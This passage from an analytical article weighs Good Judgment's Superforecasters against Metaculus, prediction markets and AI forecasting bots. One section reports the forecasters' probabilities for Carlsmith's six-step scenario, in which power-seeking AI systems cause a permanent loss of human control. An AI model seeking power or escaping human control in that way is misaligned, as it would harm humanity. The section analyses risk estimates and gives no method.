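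The public versions of the questions show how much can depend on their terms. Good Judgment Open's *When will Russia and Ukraine sign or announce an agreement* (2025) counts an indefinite ceasefire only if it covers all of Ukraine, including Donbas and Crimea. A reader who saw the fighting stop along most of the front might think the forecast had failed, even though a partial ceasefire would not count under the rules. Good Judgment Open's *Will Donald Trump win a Nobel Peace Prize in 2026?* (2025) is simpler, but its terms still had to specify that a shared prize would count.

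Results are more mixed in contests that the company did not run. Scott Alexander invited readers of his blog to predict the events of 2022, and some of the superforecasters whom Tetlock's team had identified agreed to enter. The median superforecaster beat 84% of the other participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*. But a plain average of all 508 entries also scored at the 84th percentile, whereas in Karvetski's study the typical Superforecaster beat the site's aggregate. Superforecasters did much better than the typical entrant in both cases, but someone who can collect 500 forecasts may do as well by averaging them as by finding a superforecaster.

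In a summary of its record, copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, the company claims to have beaten "all head-to-head competitors". These include the other IARPA teams, a client's experts in a contest about a new US administration's policies, and hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. The claim would be too strong if applied to superforecasters in general. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, and both beat educated members of the public by a wide margin. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

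### Forecasts about AI risk

The company has also made forecasts that nobody will be able to score for decades. Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Superforecasters to review it. Twenty-one Superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, first worked separately. They then discussed the questions as a team, joined by other Superforecasters. The final median forecasts date from May 2023.

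Carlsmith's argument has six steps, each assuming that the previous ones have come true. The first concerns systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would bring them.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone | Superforecasters after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
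| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

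The Superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build such systems and have trouble making them safe. But their median estimate of the chance that serious damage would grow into a permanent loss of control was 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. The last step is partly an ethical judgment about how bad such a future would be, so the Superforecasters' record of accurate forecasts gives them little special authority on it.

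Their final medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the overall risk was 1%. This need not be a mistake, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of people's overall answers. But some individual answers are harder to reconcile. One reviewer's six probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, yet the same person put the overall risk at 15%. The survey included a question about this problem, since people who break a risk into many steps may fail to assume that the earlier ones have happened, and so give estimates that are too low. Another reviewer put the overall risk at 0.000002%, so the 1% median summarizes a wide disagreement more than it reflects a shared view.

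The wording of a question changed the answers considerably. The same project asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of work. The Superforecasters gave it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, loss of control over it would wipe out humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey used a more demanding definition, which required AI to be a cheap substitute for all human labor or to transform the world to a similar degree, so the 40% and 13% figures don't directly conflict. The write-up also notes that nobody has tested superforecasters' accuracy over such a long period.

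If no catastrophe has happened by 2070, that will be almost no evidence that the Superforecasters' forecast of 1% was better than Carlsmith's 5%. The two forecasts gave that outcome chances of 99% and 95%, a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. Shorter-term forecasts about AI are a better guide, and superforecasters have been too cautious in those. They have since revised their views of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the most common choice among a panel of superforecasters was "technology of the decade" in the first survey and "technology of the century" by the eighth round.

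Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat but did not move far toward theirs. The reviewers' written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers on questions so different from those they had built their reputation on.

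## Comparison with Metaculus, prediction markets and AI forecasters

Anyone who wants a probability for a widely discussed event can usually get one without paying Good Judgment. The forecasting site Metaculus and the betting exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi publish probabilities, and AI systems now make forecasts on request for a few dollars. Good Judgment's service is worth its price only if its forecasts are more accurate or cover questions that these sources don't.

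### How the rivals work

Metaculus resembles Good Judgment Open. Its users compete for rankings, medals and modest cash prizes and, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, don't stake money. The fall 2026 season of the Metaculus Cup has a prize pool of $5,000, according to Metaculus. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives newer ones more weight. Few individuals beat this median, which has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus also offers clients the services of its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their accuracy and clear explanations. They are the closest equivalent to Superforecasters.

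On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts for real money. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 70 cents, the market's probability is 70%. A trader who thinks the probability is 80% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, and buying them pushes the price up. This works less well for unlikely events. A trader who is sure that a contract priced at 3 cents is worth nothing has to tie up 97 cents, perhaps for months, to earn 3 cents.

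The chance of profit also attracts insiders. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. Betting on leaked information makes the price more accurate, but it doesn't help on questions where nobody knows the answer yet.

| | Who forecasts | What they can gain | How forecasts are combined | Who sees the result |
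|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's paid service | Superforecasters, about 40 per question in 2020 | Pay, at undisclosed rates | Proprietary algorithm | Subscribers and clients |
| Good Judgment Open | Anyone | Rank, and a chance to become a Superforecaster | Crowd consensus | Everyone, free |
| Metaculus | Anyone | Rank, medals, cash prizes | Median weighted toward recent forecasts | Everyone, free |
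| Metaculus Pros | Users with strong records | Pay | Plain median on yes/no questions, in contests against AI | Clients, and readers of the contest results |
| Polymarket and Kalshi | Traders | Profit | Market price | Everyone, free |

The free probabilities are good on average. A Tel Aviv University team studied about a million of them from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold for a paper in PNAS. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). The study did not include Good Judgment.

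Some areas that matter to the company's clients were exceptions. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the probabilities were systematically too high on military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low on elections. A better forecaster could improve on the freely available price in these areas, but a client who knows the direction of the error can also correct for it without hiring anyone.

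*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) argues that good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. Testing whether Superforecasters are more accurate than a free source requires both to answer the same questions. Good Judgment has published comparisons of this kind with its own site's users, newspaper readers and Polymarket, and Metaculus has run contests between its own Pros and AI. None of these tests Superforecaster teams against Metaculus on the same questions, so they give no basis for ranking one above the other.

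### The claim about intelligence analysts

The most famous comparison is with US intelligence analysts, whom Superforecasters supposedly beat by 30% even though the analysts could read classified material. The figure goes back to a Washington Post column of November 1, 2013, by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the IARPA project. Later accounts usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, which compared forecasts on 139 questions from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method had an average Brier score of about 0.15, and the analysts had about 0.23, a difference of 34.7%. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his figure must have come from another source or from very partial results.

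The study compared aggregate forecasts, not individual Superforecasters and analysts. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, and their score is the accuracy of its prices. The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", combined weighted forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as Superforecasters, then extremized the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) argues that much of the Good Judgment Project's advantage over intelligence analysts came from its method of combining forecasts. The project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Arb infers that the project's algorithm would also have improved the analysts' forecasts if the analysts had stated probabilities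 instead of trading.

This is plausible but untested, and commenters on the review suggested other explanations: the volunteers received gift cards, and the analysts may have trusted secret information too much or traded on subjects outside their specialty. The comparison may also have slightly favored the volunteers, because the study scored questions that can close early with the tournament's flawed rule. Volunteers who stated probabilities had been competing under that rule, while traders in the markets had not. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

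Hatch replied that most of the research in the review did not include Superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining them with experts. This is a fair objection to citing the review against Superforecasters, but it applies equally to citing Goldstein's study in their favor.

In a longer reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two of the company's executives, acknowledged that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion, and that no data show whether any individual Superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They argued from indirect evidence that a prediction market of Superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market. Superforecasters had such a market in the tournament's fourth year, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. That method had beaten the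 analysts' market a year earlier.

The argument partly answers Arb, because it suggests that choosing better traders can achieve as much as a better algorithm. But it combines results from two different years and sets of questions, and a difference that is not statistically significant can still be large if the sample is small. The study does support the impressive finding that volunteers without security clearances, whose forecasts were combined by a good algorithm, had about a third less error than a market of analysts with clearances. As for experts in general, Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished one in which the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

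### Markets, polls and small elite crowds

Experiments from the tournament support Arb's point about method. In a study published in 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. Over 261 questions, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than market prices when forecasters worked in teams and the researchers weighted and extremized their forecasts. The teams' lead was largest early in long-running questions.

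In a later paper, Atanasov and colleagues found that small elite crowds beat larger, less selective ones, whether the forecasters traded or stated probabilities. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods. The finding about elite crowds supports the company's approach better than the claim about analysts does, because it compares elite and ordinary crowds using the same method.

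The tournament's markets had few traders and no real money, so the results may not carry over to Polymarket. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders produce the site's accuracy and that the majority's losses pay for it. That would be some 50,000 accounts. Unlike Good Judgment, Polymarket does not have to find these people in advance, because the prospect of winning other traders' money attracts them.

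### Federal Reserve decisions and Senate races

Financial markets are even harder to beat, but the company says its Superforecasters have consistently done so on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, gives two examples. Before the September 2025 meeting, the Superforecasters kept the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders began to bet that the Fed would stop raising rates, but the Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, which proved correct.

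The 2025 example is weak evidence. A market at 92% would score 0.0064 on the 0–1 scale, against 0 for the Superforecasters, who would have scored 1 if the Fed had not cut. The bank collapse is stronger evidence because the Superforecasters and the market really disagreed. But futures prices reflect more than forecasts, since some traders buy futures as insurance against a crisis and will pay more than they expect to get back. Two examples chosen afterward also can't establish consistency. The company could do so by publishing a score for every meeting. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and Superforecasters on meetings since November 2024, but the company's account of the test gives no scores. It says the AI, which relied heavily on market prices, only matched the market.

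After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Good Judgment Inc scored its Superforecasters' probabilities and Polymarket's prices for 16 Senate races, both taken from the day before the vote. The Superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These figures assumed that Mary Peltola would win Alaska, where counting continued for two weeks. The Associated Press called the race for her on November 17 (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), so the scores need no correction.

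Good Judgment doesn't say which Brier scale it used, but it must have used the 0–1 scale. The Superforecasters' average of 0.086 over 16 races makes a total of 1.38, and on the 0–2 scale their scores in Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina alone would add up to 1.85. Their scores would therefore need doubling before being compared with those in the COVID-19 review or on Good Judgment Open.

Polymarket's total error was larger by 16 × 0.015, or 0.24. Five races, all won by Democrats, account for slightly more than that:

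| Race | Superforecasters' probability for the winner | Polymarket's | Difference in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

Polymarket scored better in Maine, Nebraska and Alaska, which narrowed the gap. Iowa accounts for 39% of the gap and was the only race where the Superforecasters and Polymarket favored different candidates. The Superforecasters considered that race nearly even. If the Democrat, Josh Turek, had lost, the Superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

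The races are not independent either, so the test is closer to one observation than to 16. In all five, the Superforecasters were more optimistic than Polymarket about the Democrat, and Democrats did very well that night. One correct judgment about the national mood could explain the whole result, and the Superforecasters would have lost the contest with the same judgment in a good year for Republicans.

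The comparison was fair in other ways. Good Judgment had sent the forecasts to paying subscribers before the vote. It also doesn't seem to have picked the date to suit itself, since its lead over Polymarket in Kansas had been much larger a week earlier, when it gave the eventual winner a 52% chance, compared with 38% on Polymarket.

### AI forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only AI leaderboard that includes superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, searches for news, runs several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least the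 observed margin 41% of the time by chance. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so the case for their parity is weaker.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction sites. These questions often concern one-off events, so they test judgment better than ForecastBench's other questions, which are about data series such as stock prices. But the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions, and it warns that the estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in fall 2026.

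Metaculus has people and machines answer the same questions. In its spring 2026 contest, ten Pros and ten leading bots forecast on 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. On a yes/no question that resolves "yes", the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

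so zero means a tie. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 that summer, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the Pros gave the right answer 70%, a score of −20.03 would correspond to bots that gave it 57%, and −0.26 to bots that gave it 69.8%. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. The spring result still leaves room for a real lead for the Pros of almost 5 points, by the margin of error that Metaculus gives. Four of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

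A bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer season by August 20, and AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. He has an interest in the matter because he works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but he also cautions that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

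Good Judgment disputes these results as a measure of its own forecasters. In July it pointed out that ForecastBench had measured individual Superforecasters who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, while its clients pay for teams that debate and revise theirs. It also raised the problem of AI systems copying market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies the market can score well on public questions, but it can't do this when a client asks a new question that has no market price.

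In August, Hatch went further in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, writing that nobody had tested AI against Superforecasters on the same questions, at the same time, with the same information and under the same rules. He added that Metaculus's Pros are good but not Superforecasters. The company has invited the leading AI labs to such a contest and says none has accepted.

Hatch is right that this test has not been run, and the research on teams gives the company reason to expect a better result than ForecastBench's baseline. But the Metaculus contests come close to it, because the Pros are also elite forecasters chosen for their records and could share their reasoning. To be clearly ahead of the best bots, the company's teams would have to be clearly better than the Pros, and Hatch gives no scores to show that they are. In July the company cited the Pros' "large margin" over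 AI as evidence in its favor, but the spring contest had already taken place by then, and the margin had fallen to 1.25 points.

AI's other advantage is price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts are close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right. At $8 each, a client who would otherwise pay a human team tens of thousands of dollars and wait weeks could ask FutureSearch's system a thousand questions for $8,000. De Neufville argues that one probability is seldom enough for a decision, because people need to explore many alternatives and learn what would make each more likely. Human panels are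 often too slow and expensive for that.

Even if Superforecasters remain slightly more accurate, many clients won't pay that much more for a small improvement. The company is most exposed on short-term questions with plenty of public data. Hatch expects AI to do very well on these, but to find it harder to forecast geopolitics, policy and emerging technology, where data are sparse and much of the work is choosing the question. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander they thought AI was also still worse than top superforecasters, though improving, at questions of the form "if we do this, how likely is that?" Clients care about such questions because they are choosing what to do. Neither side has an advantage in forecasting AI progress. Earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that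 year, and it did so in November.

Good Judgment's position is "Superforecasters plus AI", according to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The company already uses AI to write questions and reports, is building forecasting tools, and keeps people involved in all client work. It says language models have not matched its Superforecasters in that work, but admits the sample is small. Clients could judge what the Superforecasters add if the company recorded the AI's probability before the Superforecasters saw it, and later published the scores of both.
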